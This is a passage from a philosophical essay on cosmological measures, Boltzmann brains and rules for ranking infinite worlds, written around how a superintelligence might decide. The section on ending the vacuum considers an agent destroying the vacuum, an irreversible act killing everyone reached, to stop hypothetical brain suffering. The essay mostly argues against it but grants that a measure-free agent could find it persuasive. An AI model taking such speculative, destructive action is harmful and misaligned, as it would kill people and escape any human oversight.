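The last two entries are upper limits, and nobody has a realistic design for either computer. Both limits assume that the right computation is enough for a mind, which some of the physicists who made the estimates doubt. So the main danger to the leading measures is from exotic minds in exotic vacua. By another string-theory estimate, our own vacuum decays at a rate of at least exp(−10^60), so only brains lighter than about a millionth of a gram could form faster than it decays.

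Other measures give different answers for the same universe. Page (2006), in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, imagines people who make frequent, orderly observations for 100 years while young, then rare, confused ones for trillions of years while senile. Over a whole life, the confused observations outnumber the orderly ones. But if the population grows fast enough, the young make more observations than the old at any given date. Linde had used this kind of reasoning to show that a cutoff in proper time can keep Boltzmann brains from outnumbering ordinary observers. Page thinks it is more natural to count everything in one connected region of our vacuum. Boltzmann brains then outnumber ordinary observers unless the vacuum has a half-life of less than about 20 billion years. This is because a region that expands faster than it decays has an infinite expected future, while the number of ordinary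 observers in it may be finite.

| Measure | Do brains dominate? |
|---|---|
| Proper time | No, but the youngness problem rules it out |
| Stationary | No |
| Scale factor and fat geodesic | Only if some vacuum fails the decay condition |
| Causal patch and light-cone time | Only if some vacuum fails the decay condition |
| Pocket-based | Apparently yes |
| Everything in one connected region | Yes, unless our vacuum decays within about 20 billion years |

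The condition is slightly easier to meet with the local version of the scale-factor clock. This clock nearly stops in galaxies, so the count includes more ordinary observers but almost the same number of Boltzmann brains.

### Whether anyone could believe in such a universe

Physicists usually reject a measure if it implies that Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary observers, but they disagree about why. The simplest argument is that you would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain in such a universe, and you can see that you are not. De Simone and colleagues add that a Boltzmann brain's next observation should be incoherent, whereas our world stays orderly from one moment to the next.

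Carroll does not think this evidence is available. Chance will also produce observers with arms and legs, in offices, looking at what seems to be radiation from the big bang. Checking again a second later and finding the radiation still there would not rule out that you are one of them, because in a universe of random fluctuations, nearly everyone who remembers making that check has also just formed by chance, along with the memory.

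Carroll therefore makes a different argument. If astronomy and physics lead you to a theory in which almost everyone with your experiences is a fluctuation, you should conclude that you are probably one too, and that your knowledge of astronomy and physics appeared in your head at random. That removes your reason for believing the theory. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving it a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

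Both arguments assume that you should reason as if you were a typical observer. Hartle and Srednicki object that this assumption can settle questions that should require investigation. Suppose biologists think there is a 50 percent chance that Jupiter's atmosphere contains 10^12 intelligent beings. If you reason as a typical inhabitant of the solar system, the fact that you are human makes their existence less than 1 percent likely, even if nobody has looked for them. Hartle and Srednicki say that a cosmological theory needs a separate assumption about which observers we might be, and that we are free to choose one that excludes Boltzmann brains.

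Carroll accepts the point about Jupiter but not the conclusion. He suggests treating yourself as typical only of observers with exactly your evidence. The Jovians have different evidence, so you learn nothing about them, but Boltzmann brains with your memories remain in the group. Excluding those brains would mean relying on a fact that nobody in your position can check. Maggiani defends a similar principle in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*. Two observers in the same universe with the same evidence agree on every fact except which of them they are, so the hypothesis that you are one can't be simpler or explain more than the hypothesis that you are the other.

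This seems to me to be the stronger side of the dispute, though it does not establish that the prior should be zero.

 

Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, shows a problem with assigning a prior of zero to universes full of Boltzmann brains. The reason for rejecting those universes should apply equally to universes full of other deceived minds, such as simulated people with false memories. Suppose humanity builds machinery that will create vast numbers of these minds if its sensors detect a nuclear war, and not otherwise. If worlds with many deceived minds have almost no probability, we should expect either that the machinery will fail however carefully we build it, or that there will never be a nuclear war. A superintelligence that followed this rule could try to prevent anything it disliked by building similar machinery. Maggiani also cites the philosopher Matthew Kotzen's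 objection that a theory can undermine its own evidence and still be fairly likely, as with the theory that a conspiracy controls everything you read.

Elga doubts that the instability is real. In his example, you swallow a pill and then seem to read on the bottle that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you took it, you can't trust the label, which was your only reason to think you took it. But you can still reach a stable conclusion, because a random impression is much more likely if you took the drug than if you didn't. If it is 1,000 times more likely, then on Elga's assumptions seeing those words multiplies the odds that you took the drug by at least 1,000. In a more realistic case, the bottle might also be mislabelled or your eyes might be failing, so you should conclude only that "something fishy is going on".

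Elga thinks the evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains may call for a similar response, in which you don't become confident that you are a brain but don't simply keep trusting ordinary science either. He tentatively concludes that instability does not solve the problem. Maggiani proposes that the problem arises because physicists have applied the standard model of cosmology far outside the range where it works. Quantum field theory is extremely accurate but fails at very short distances, and a theory tested over 14 billion years may similarly fail over e^(10^66) years. This explanation requires no new rule of reasoning and leaves the evidence for the big bang intact.

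### Physical ways out

Fast vacuum decay is the most direct solution. Measurements of the Higgs boson suggest our vacuum might conceivably decay over a period comparable to the universe's present age. Carroll estimates that even at that rate, the chance of a bubble of new vacuum reaching the Earth during a century-long life is only about 10^-8. Under the leading measures, a vastly slower decay would be enough to solve the problem.

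Empty space may instead produce no brains at all. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack argue that its quantum state eventually stops changing, so no brain can assemble. A detector would register particles, but only because the detector itself is out of equilibrium, and empty space contains no detectors. If they are right, Γ_BB is zero and every vacuum of this kind meets the decay condition.

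This depends on two disputed assumptions. The first concerns what counts as an event happening. Some physicists hold that an event happens whenever it belongs to a suitable set of quantum histories, and by that standard brains would form in almost any cosmology. The second is that space settles down completely. It can't if the region inside our horizon is a closed system with a finite number of quantum states, because such a system must eventually return close to its earlier states, so fluctuations never stop. Carroll notes that a single vacuum with exactly zero energy would make the number of states infinite and might let the other vacua settle.

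The brains might also never form because dark energy may be fading. The calculations above assume that its density stays constant forever, but recent observations have put this in doubt. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the three-year galaxy map from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) strengthened the case for weakening dark energy, but only in combination with other data, and a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant density. Lee (2026), in *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*, describes DESI's five-year map and finds that the nature of dark energy seems less certain as astronomers survey more of the universe.

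Other evidence from the autumn of 2026 points towards changing dark energy. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports on a catalogue of exploding stars that favours dark energy varying over time. The final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, but calls a big crunch a remote possibility.

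Fading dark energy may not be enough to prevent Boltzmann brains. If dark energy falls to zero, the temperature of empty space falls with it, and by the formula above brains soon stop forming. If the universe collapses, it will almost certainly end before the first brain appears. But if dark energy settles at any positive value, however small, space keeps a nonzero temperature and brains eventually form, unless the vacuum decays first. Even if our own vacuum avoids the problem, we still wouldn't know whether others in the multiverse meet the condition.

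### What the brains would do to an agent's priorities

Suppose that none of these solutions works and that a superintelligence weights value by a measure in which brains dominate. Let s be the share of the weight that belongs to ordinary observers, u_O the average value of their experiences and u_B the average value of the brains' experiences. The value of the universe is then

V = s × u_O + (1 − s) × u_B.

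With Freivogel's figures, s is about e^(−10^123). If every civilisation in the universe went from misery to bliss, V would change by about that much.

The agent still ranks ordinary plans the same way if nothing it does affects the brains, because their term is then the same for every plan. The tiny remaining differences still favour curing diseases over spreading them. The ranking changes once some action has any chance of affecting the brains. An action with one chance in 10^100 of reducing their share of the weight by one percentage point would matter more than everything a civilisation could build, unless the brains' experiences were almost exactly as good as everyone else's. The agent would then neglect ordinary lives as much as an agent that cares only whether infinite value exists.

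An agent that accepted this result would base all its priorities on physics that, by Carroll's argument, it has no good reason to believe. Hartle and Srednicki's proposal would allow the agent to believe that it is not a Boltzmann brain, but this doesn't help, because the brains would still exist and their pain would still count.

Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, denies that the brains are conscious. Most people who think about the problem assume that an experience depends only on what happens inside the brain, so a perfect replica of your brain would feel what you feel. Saad explores the opposite view, that two identical brains can have different experiences because their surroundings differ. If brains formed by chance feel nothing, they give us no reason to doubt that we are ordinary observers, and it doesn't matter morally how many of them there are.

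A modest version of this view fails, because chance would also produce brains with bodies, rooms and planets around them. Saad therefore sketches a theory in which each experience depends directly on the state of the entire universe. He admits that the laws connecting matter and experience would then have to be finely tuned so that ordinary observers were conscious and the rest were not. The view would also complicate a superintelligence's plans to build minds, because it could no longer assume that a mind with the right internal workings would be conscious.

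The agent could instead grant that Boltzmann brains are conscious but still give them no weight. This is hard to defend morally, because pain is just as bad when it arises by chance. A better reason to ignore them is practical. A Boltzmann brain vanishes before any long-term plan can take effect, so the agent's long-term plans matter only if the agent is an ordinary observer.

### Choosing when you might be a brain

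Stuart Armstrong, whose anthropic decision theory came up earlier, has a formula that makes this precise. Let P be the probability that the agent is a Boltzmann brain at this moment. Let U(a) be the value of the long-term results of action a if the agent is ordinary, H(a) the happiness the action brings an ordinary agent, and H_B(a) the happiness it brings a brain. A brain has no long-term results, so an agent that considers only what it causes should choose the action with the highest value of

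P × H_B(a) + (1 − P) × (U(a) + H(a)).

For example, an agent can spend the next ten seconds working, which produces long-term results worth 10 units but no happiness, or enjoying itself, which produces 1 unit of happiness and nothing else. If P is the probability that the agent is a Boltzmann brain, working has an expected value of 10 × (1 − P), while enjoyment is worth 1 either way. The agent should keep working unless P is above 90 percent, so a moderate chance of being a Boltzmann brain changes little. But if Boltzmann brains dominate as completely as they do in Freivogel's figures, P is almost exactly 1, and the agent should abandon every long-term project to enjoy the moment.

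An altruistic agent that follows functional decision theory, and so treats its choice as shared by everyone who runs the same decision procedure, needs a different formula. It adds up the happiness of all the brains that would choose as it does:

U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b) × H_b(a).

Here P(b) is the probability that brain b exists, not the probability that the agent is b. In the same example, the agent favors enjoyment if the expected number of such brains is more than nine. With e^(10^122) brains in the universe, it could do so even if it were practically certain that it was not one of them.

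Most of the brains drop out of this sum, however, because they exist only for an instant and do not choose anything. To count, a brain has to last long enough to make the decision and feel the result, perhaps a second or more, and its decision has to cause what it feels next. If you decide to be happy, you change which momentary brains match you, without making any of them happier. A brain must also reason as the agent does to count, and a machine far heavier than a human brain would have far fewer such replicas. A thousand-tonne computer is a million times heavier than a one-kilogram brain, so at a given temperature the negative exponent in its formation rate is a million times larger.

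### Whether ending the vacuum could be a duty

A half-serious argument that has circulated online holds that if Boltzmann brains suffer and will keep forming forever, the most important thing a civilisation could do might be to end the vacuum that produces them. If the vacuum that replaced it did not allow brains to exist, this would prevent an infinite amount of suffering. It would also kill everyone the new vacuum reached and remove every good future they might have had.

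The argument assumes that the brains suffer more than they enjoy, but nobody knows whether they do. Animals evolved intense pain because mistakes can be fatal. These brains did not evolve, so their pleasures and pains might balance. Suffering could still predominate if pleasure needs a more delicate arrangement than distress, or if a half-working brain is more likely to be in distress, but both are guesses. How the agent aggregates value also matters, because one that maximised the average V would want to remove even happy brains if ordinary observers were happier.

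Even a successful attempt would leave most of space unchanged. A bubble of new vacuum spreads at nearly the speed of light, so it could never reach the most distant galaxies, just as no signal sent from here could. Brains would keep forming everywhere the bubble didn't reach. Bubbles from many civilisations could fill space only if they started close enough together everywhere, and we have no evidence that civilisations are spaced that closely.

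The argument also needs a measure that gives the brains enormous weight, and physicists reject such measures. If one of the leading measures is right and every vacuum meets the decay condition, our vacuum will probably decay before even one brain forms in a typical horizon-sized region. The brains' combined weight would then be negligible, and ending the vacuum early would prevent very little suffering while sacrificing almost everything of value. If the brains do dominate, the agent has little reason to trust the physics that implies they do, and it would be using that physics to justify an irreversible act.

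An agent that counts the brains without any measure could still find the argument persuasive. If expansion outpaces decay, as it may, the space within the agent's reach will eventually produce infinitely many brains, however slowly they form. The agent would then be weighing an infinite but speculative harm against the finite number of lives it was certain to destroy, and a measure was supposed to keep that kind of long-shot reasoning in check.

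## Ways to rank infinite worlds without a physical measure

An agent that only wants to know which of two worlds is better may not need to know how common each kind of event is. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules that compare infinite worlds directly, without taking any weights from physics. Before relying on one of these rules, a superintelligence could test whether it counts saving one life as an improvement, avoids presence-or-absence fanaticism, still works if Boltzmann brains form forever, and gives the same ranking regardless of where or in what order the agent counts.

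### Adding up the differences

The simplest rules never add up a whole world. They match each location in one world with the same location in the other and add up the differences. A location is whatever the rule attaches value to, usually a person or a point in space and time. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, imagines an agent that can save either one person (A) or five others (B to F), in a universe with infinitely many other people. If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, the comparison looks like this:

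| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same |
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 4, so saving five is better, even though both worlds have the same infinite total. In general, world a is better than world b if

Σ [V_a(l) − V_b(l)] > 0,

where V_a(l) is the value at location l in world a, and the sum comes out the same in whatever order one adds it. Almost every proposal in this field agrees with this rule, because it follows from principles that are hard to reject. One is the Pareto principle, which says that a world is better if it is better at some locations and worse at none.

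The rule gives no answer when there are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) describes an endless line of people in which an agent must let either every second person die or every fifth. In each group of ten, the second option saves people 2, 4, 6 and 8 and loses person 5, compared with the first. With four gains for each loss, it seems clearly better. But, as with the lists of happy and unhappy lives, counting in a different order could put the losses ahead.

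### Expansionism

Expansionism fixes the order by counting outwards from a point. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed it in 1997. One adds up the value of each world inside a region, lets the region grow evenly in all directions, and prefers the world that eventually takes the lead and keeps it. In Wilkinson's version the regions are spheres in space and time. World a is better than world b if, for every starting point p, there is some radius r₀ such that for all r > r₀,

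Σ [V_a(x) − V_b(x)] > 0, summed over all points x within distance r of p.

If the sum instead reaches zero and stays there, whatever the starting point, the worlds are equally good. In the endless line, the count runs as follows:

| People counted | Survivors if every second person dies | Survivors if every fifth person dies | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 300 |
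| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 300,000 |

Starting elsewhere in the line changes the early figures but not the winner.

Vallentyne and Kagan did not say what the regions had to be made of, so one could also start with everyone of a certain height or name and then add others. A finite piece of spacetime can hold only a finite amount of value, but Wilkinson points out that in an infinite universe infinitely many people are called Xavier, so starting with them would include an infinite amount of value at the first step.

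If an agent saves one life and changes nothing else, the total inside the sphere is higher by one once the sphere reaches that life, and it stays higher as the sphere grows. Expansionism also counts repeats, so a world with infinitely many happy lives at every moment from now on ranks above a world with infinitely many at only one moment, although both contain the same kinds of life and the same infinite total. Expansionism therefore avoids both the totals-only and the kinds-only forms of fanaticism.

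It is also impartial in one sense, because swapping the fortunes of any finite number of people doesn't change the ranking. Explicitly discounting distant or future lives would violate this condition.

### Improving places or improving people

Whether one infinite world is better than another can depend on whether we compare them place by place or person by person. Wilkinson imagines infinitely many dancers in a line. In one dance, every second position is pleasant, and in the other only every fourth. The dancers stand in a different order in each dance, so that each dancer enjoys both dances equally. The first dance is better if we compare positions, because some are better and none is worse, but the dances are equally good if we compare dancers.

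The conflict is much starker in a world where immortal people are spread evenly through infinite space and all start out happy. Misery then spreads from one point at a tenth of the speed of light and is permanent, so each person is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever. But at any date, only a finite number of people are miserable. If one year counts as one light-year in measuring the growing sphere, only about one part in 2,400 of the future inside a large sphere is miserable. Expansionism therefore ranks this world above its opposite, in which everyone starts out miserable and happiness spreads, even though everyone there eventually becomes happy forever.

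That is a strong reason to count people instead of places. Wilkinson replies that counting people makes almost everything incomparable. Take the endless line again, and call the world where every second person dies W1 and the world where every fifth dies W2. Because both worlds have infinitely many survivors and infinitely many victims, we can put the same people in different positions to make two further worlds:

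- W3 has the same pattern of deaths as W1, but everyone in it does at least as well as in W2, and some do better.
- W4 has the same pattern of deaths as W2, but everyone in it does at most as well as in W1, and some do worse.

If improving people always improves a world, W3 is better than W2, and W1 is better than W4. Suppose W2 is at least as good as W1. Then W4 must be at least as good as W3, since only the names have changed. The ranking is now circular, because W2 is at least as good as W1, which is better than W4, which is at least as good as W3, which is better than W2. A similar circle follows if W1 is at least as good as W2. So neither W1 nor W2 can be at least as good as the other, and the agent has no basis for preferring fewer deaths.

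The philosopher Amanda Askell accepts this result. Wilkinson rejects it and gives up the principle about people. I think the choice matters less than it seems for an agent that can move only finitely many people, because Wilkinson's rule then never conflicts with improving people. But an agent that chose for infinitely many copies could face the conflict. Jonsson (2021) also stresses in *Infinite utility* that verdicts can depend on which locations a rule uses, so an agent has to defend both its choice of locations and its method of adding.

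A rule that ignores position altogether also fails, because it cannot always rank an improved world above the original. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … have the same infinite number of ones and the same infinite number of zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. A rule that ignores all rearrangements has to call them equal, even though the first is higher at some positions and lower at none. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) cites the stronger result that no rule can give every world a numerical score if it counts every improvement and is indifferent to swaps among finitely many people.

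An agent could follow standard decision theory, as a reader of *On infinite ethics* suggested. The theory's axioms imply that the agent acts as if each world's value were an ordinary number. But to value infinite worlds this way, the agent would have to ignore some improvements or favour some people over others.

### No shared "now" to expand from

Expansionism also needs a distance that combines space and time, and relativity makes ordinary distances depend on the observer's speed. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a planet called Erid, where happy people are born at regular intervals forever. A passing spacecraft can leave the planet alone or set it moving. The inhabitants' lives are the same either way, so the two worlds should be equally good.

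Suppose the spacecraft would set Erid moving at 80 percent of the speed of light, though any speed causes the same problem. Consider a birth three years after the visit by Erid's own clocks. If the planet stays where it is, the birth happens three years later in the same place, at a distance of 3 from the visit. If the planet moves, its clocks run slow as measured by observers who stayed behind, so for them the birth happens five years later and four light-years away, at a distance of √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4. The sphere therefore reaches each birth sooner if the planet stays still, so under expansionism it is better to leave Erid alone. Observers travelling with the moving planet could do the same calculation and reach the opposite conclusion, and physics gives no reason to prefer either point of view.

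All observers do agree on a different quantity, the spacetime interval, which in these units is

s² = x² − t²,

where x is the distance in space and t the distance in time. For the birth on the stationary planet it is 0 − 9 = −9, and for the birth on the moving planet it is 16 − 25 = −9. The obvious repair is to count events in order of |s²|, so that the two births cancel. But all the points on the path of a light ray have an interval of zero from its source, however far the ray travels. A region defined this way stretches out forever and may contain infinite value.

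Wilkinson solves this by starting from a point in the agent's past. An agent can affect only events that a signal from it could reach, and only a finite part of each region contains such events. The two worlds are the same everywhere else, so the difference between them is finite at every stage. World a is better than world b if its lead is finite and stays positive beyond some interval from at least one starting point, and there is no starting point from which its lead is finite and permanently negative. Under this rule, both versions of Erid are equally good, however fast the judge is moving.

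Because gravity curves spacetime, Wilkinson replaces the interval with its counterpart for curved space and applies the method to the surroundings of a single massive body. He expects it to work in an expanding universe too, but does not prove this. The rule can also rank worlds inconsistently, so that a beats b and b beats c but a does not beat c. To prevent this, he recommends a refinement he first developed for a different problem.

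### When random good and bad continue forever

Real actions seldom have just one effect. Someone who helps a pedestrian cross a road delays a few drivers, one of whom gets home later and conceives a different child, and that child's life alters who is born in every later generation. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson models this with a writer, Rita, who can finish a paper that will save k lives or watch television. Her choice also causes an endless series of random differences X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each as likely to be good as bad. As the sphere grows, the lead of the world in which she writes is

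k + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_n.

This sum is a random walk, and with probability 1 it keeps returning to zero, no matter how large k is. Neither world stays ahead permanently, so expansionism does not imply that writing the paper was better. The same would be true if a superintelligence saved a billion lives.

Wilkinson's refinement looks at how far each world leads, and for how much of the expansion. If L(s) is the lead of world a at radius s, the rule uses the area under the graph of the lead,

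A(r) = ∫ L(s) ds, taken from 0 to r.

World a is better than world b if the area under a's running lead in total value grows towards plus infinity from every starting point, and the worlds are equal if that area stays bounded. This rule works well when the lead changes in a regular pattern. Suppose a queen founds a yearly festival that will continue forever, and starting it half a year later would make the first one better by 0.01. With the later date, the running total is behind by about 1 for half of each year and ahead by 0.01 for the other half. The original rule, which compares the running totals directly, gives no verdict because the lead keeps switching. The area rule ranks the earlier date higher.

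Wilkinson argues that the refinement also solves Rita's problem, because the area under a random walk eventually leaves any fixed limits, so one of the two worlds must be strictly better. This doesn't follow, because the area keeps changing sign as it grows. After n steps, a random walk is typically about √n from where it began, and the area is about n√n. By step 10,000n, later chance effects have typically added an area about a million times n√n, far more than the earlier steps contribute. This new area is as likely to be negative as positive, so each such stretch is almost like a new coin toss, and each world has the larger area infinitely often. The refined rule therefore cannot rank the two worlds either. According to the abstract of Wilkinson's *Chaos, add infinitum*, existing proposals cannot compare infinite outcomes that differ by chaotic effects. The paper offers a way to compare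 them, though with "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works".

A more convincing reply is that Rita can choose without knowing which world will turn out better. She has to choose before the random effects happen, and they are equally likely to be good or bad whichever option she takes. If she compares probabilities instead of final outcomes, the random effects cancel and the k lives remain.

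### Shaping the far future in an infinite world

*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) turns this reply into a general rule. The paper defends longtermism, the view that an action's moral value depends mainly on its possible effects on the far future. The usual argument for longtermism adds up expected value over all the people who may ever live, so it seems to fail if the universe contains infinite value.

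Their rule compares options by the probabilities they give to different values at each location. Let P_a(V(l) = v) be the probability that location l has value v if the agent chooses option a. Option a is better than option b if

Σ v × [P_a(V(l) = v) − P_b(V(l) = v)] > 0,

where the sum runs over every location and every possible value, and again must not depend on the order of adding. A location drops out whenever its probabilities are the same under both options, even if the choice would in fact change what happens there.

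In one of their examples, two options differ at only three locations:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 2 for certain | 2 or 0, equally likely | 0 for certain | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Second option | 2 or 0, equally likely | 0 for certain | 2 or 0, equally likely | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

The first option is better, however many other locations there are and whatever they contain. An agent that can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe may therefore calculate as if nothing else existed. This supports the earlier idea of counting only what is within reach. The agent still cares equally about distant places, but they make no difference to this choice.

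The rule handles endless Boltzmann brains well. Our actions may slightly alter gravity and electric fields, and so determine which brains eventually form. But we have no evidence that one option makes a happy brain at a given place and time more likely than another option does, so the brains cancel out when we compare the options.

An act that ended our vacuum would be an exception, because it would predictably prevent Boltzmann brains from forming. If some of them would be happy and others miserable, the sum would contain infinitely many positive and negative terms, and the rule would give no answer. Bostrom and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius have proposed a stronger rule that first calculates the expected value at each location and then adds up the results. If the average brain would suffer even slightly, that rule would count ending the vacuum as an infinite gain.

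The stronger rule has a serious fault, though. In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson objects to it with the case of a new energy source whose benefits are finite but whose pollution harms people forever. In a simplified version, a plan harms every generation by 1/2 and gives one generation, chosen at random, a benefit. Generation n has a probability of 1/2^n of being chosen, and its benefit would be 2^n. Each generation therefore has an expected benefit of 1 and an expected net gain of 1/2, so the stronger rule recommends the plan. But whichever generation is chosen, the total harm is infinite and the benefit is finite, and a superintelligence that followed the rule would choose the plan knowing this.

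Tarsney and Wilkinson's own rule can also favour long shots. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. If an action raises the probability of an endless happy population from 50 to 51 percent, the sum is infinite, and no finite loss can outweigh it. They accept this and say that theories like theirs should be "fanatical about infinite improvements". They think this strengthens the case for longtermism, since such improvements would almost all lie in the far future. A superintelligence that followed the rule would be back to searching endlessly for infinite value, which a measure was supposed to prevent.

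The rule does not settle some choices of this kind. For example, suppose an agent can make it more likely that an endless future population will have welfare levels of 2, 6, 2, 6, … and less likely that it will have levels of 3, 4, 3, 4, …. The first pattern has the higher average, but half of the locations do worse under it. Under expansionism, the first pattern would be better if the levels alternated evenly through space and time. Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that if most important choices were like this, there would be good reason to stop adding up value altogether. They still find that approach more plausible than the alternatives they consider, such as discounting the future or ignoring small probabilities.

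In 2025, a user of an online forum objected to the idea of an "affectable" part of the universe. They argued that giving all times equal weight presupposes eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real, and that if the future already exists in a fixed block of spacetime, it is unclear how anyone could affect it. The usual answer is that an action affects a later event if the event would have been different had the agent acted differently, which can be true even in a fixed block. Giving future people equal weight also doesn't require that they already exist. Nor does the objection depend on the universe being infinite. If it succeeded, it would apply equally to pulling a child out of a pond in a small, finite universe.

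### Pivato's average

The economist Marcus Pivato takes a different approach and ranks each world by an average. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe* (Pivato, 2023), he starts from the observation that population ethics usually weighs the number of people against their quality of life. If every available world has an infinite population, he argues, this trade-off no longer means anything. He proposes the spatiotemporal Cesàro average,

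the limit, as r goes to infinity, of (1/N(r)) × Σ u(x_n),

where N(r) is the number of people within distance r of some centre, and the sum adds up the welfare u(x_n) of those people. If every second person in an endless line dies and surviving is worth 1, the average is 1/2. If every fifth person dies, it is 4/5.

An average's main advantage is that it can compare worlds without matching their inhabitants. Pivato doubts that a person in one world could be "the same person" as someone in a very different world, even with the same name and genes. The average can also rank any two worlds in which the limit exists, whereas the rival rules he discusses leave some pairs unranked. Many infinite rearrangements of people leave the average unchanged, provided that people do not move too far relative to the size of the region. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) gives a new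 argument for ranking endless series of generations by this kind of average, using weaker assumptions about when the same change should count equally in different worlds.

Pivato also avoids the problem of Erid. In *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (Pivato, 2023), he counts a life once it fits inside the region as measured by an observer at any of a range of speeds, and widens that range as the region grows. He proves that the result does not depend on the chosen centre or speed, on one important condition. The population must grow more slowly than exponentially, so that

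N(r + R) / N(r) → 1 for every fixed R.

This means that a band of fixed width around the edge eventually contains a negligible share of the people counted. The condition holds for people spread evenly through ordinary flat space. It fails if the population doubles whenever r increases by one, because the outermost band of width one always contains half of the people counted. Eternal inflation, for which physicists invented their measures, produces this kind of growth, so the guarantee for the average fails there.

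The limit may also fail to exist in a simpler world. Suppose welfare runs 0, then one +1 and one −1, then two of each, then four of each, and so on. Average welfare is 0 after 7 people, 4/11 after 11, 0 again after 15, and 8/23 after 23. It keeps moving between zero and slightly more than a third.

As with any average over an infinite population, a single agent can change this one only together with its copies. The average also doesn't depend on how many people there are. If every region of space had twice as many people with the same mix of good and bad lives, a density would count the extra lives, but the average would stay the same. A superintelligence ranking worlds by the average would therefore have no reason to fill empty galaxies with people exactly as happy as everyone else.

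Boltzmann brains cause problems however one counts them. In a region of fixed size around our galaxy, they could eventually account for almost all of the average. Across all of expanding space, their number grows exponentially, which violates Pivato's condition.

On the other hand, averaging has the advantage of giving a tiny chance of an endless paradise only a tiny value, as value weighting does, if the value of a single life is bounded.

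### How these rules differ from the physicists' cutoffs

| Rule | Does one saved life count? | Does it avoid fanaticism? | What happens with endless Boltzmann brains? | Does place or order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionism | Yes, unless random effects continue forever | Only partly, since long shots at infinite gains can still dominate | It gives no verdict if an act reshuffles the brains at random | Place matters, and so does the observer's speed |
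| Expansionism, relativistic version | Yes, unless random effects continue forever | Only partly, for the same reason | It gives no verdict if an act reshuffles the brains at random | Place matters, but speed does not |
| Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule | Yes, even if random effects continue forever | Only partly, for the same reason | They cancel, unless an act predictably affects them | Order does not matter, but the choice between people and places can |
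| Pivato's average | No, unless copies act too | Yes, if the value of a life has limits | They take over the average or leave it without a reliable value | Place matters, but centre and speed do not if the population grows slowly |

Expansionism and a cutoff both count events inside a growing region. A cutoff compares how often different kinds of event occur, which gives late events less weight in an exponentially growing universe. Expansionism instead subtracts one world's total from another's, so an early life and a late life count equally once the region is large enough to include the results of both plans.

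A superintelligence that counted only the differences it caused would therefore plan very differently under these rules. If waiting let it support ten times as many lives, it would wait as long as necessary, provided the delay carried no risk. It would count any gain from a trillion-year sleep in full, and it would accept the very long delays for safety that make sense without a discount. Delay would still matter, as the queen's festival shows, but only because of whatever the agent lost by starting late. Pivato's average has no discount either, because it weights everyone in the region equally.

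The discount can return when an agent chooses for all its copies. Suppose each pocket universe in the toy universe, where the number of new pockets doubles each round, contains a copy of the agent that can support one life at once or ten lives four rounds later. By the end of round ten, there have been 1,023 lives if every copy acts at once and 630 if every copy waits, and acting at once stays ahead in every later round. An expansionist that counted round by round would therefore refuse to wait, just as it would under a cutoff. If it counted pocket by pocket, it would wait, because each pocket would then have ten lives instead of one.

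Neither of the other approaches settles this case. Wilkinson's relativistic rule assumes that the two worlds differ only where the agent's own signals can reach, which is not true here, and Pivato's condition on growth is not met. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule does not rank the worlds because there are infinitely many gains and losses. To choose for all its copies in an eternally inflating universe, the agent would still have to decide in what order to count pocket universes, which is the problem physicists' measures were meant to solve.

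## Deciding without knowing which measure is right

A superintelligence may have to act before anyone knows which measure is right or whether it should also weight value. It could then divide its confidence among the candidates. Let m stand for a complete proposal, such as the scale-factor cutoff together with value weighting. Let P(m) be the agent's credence in that proposal, meaning the probability it gives to the proposal being right, and let V_m(a) be the value of action a if the proposal is right. The obvious rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

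V(a) = Σ P(m) V_m(a).

This rule needs a number from every proposal, but expansionism sometimes gives no verdict and so cannot always supply one. A proposal that adds up totals may give an infinite value, in which case it determines the decision even if the credence in it is only one in 10^100.

Hyperreal numbers extend the ordinary numbers so that adding one to an infinite number makes it larger. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses them to track finite and infinite changes together, but concludes that the method needs substantial further development to work in a physically realistic universe. Even a fully developed method would not protect this rule, because one percent of an infinite hyperreal number is larger than any finite number.

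### How a one percent credence can decide

Fanaticism can return even when every number is finite. Take again the civilisation that could last for 10^14 years, and suppose that a delay of a billion years would cut its risk of extinction by one percentage point. Under the scale-factor cutoff with a smoothed clock, its future is worth 5 billion weighted years. The delay loses about 0.9 billion of them, and the extra safety adds back only about 0.04 billion. Under the stationary measure, which has no such discount, the delay loses one billion years and gains 1,000 billion.

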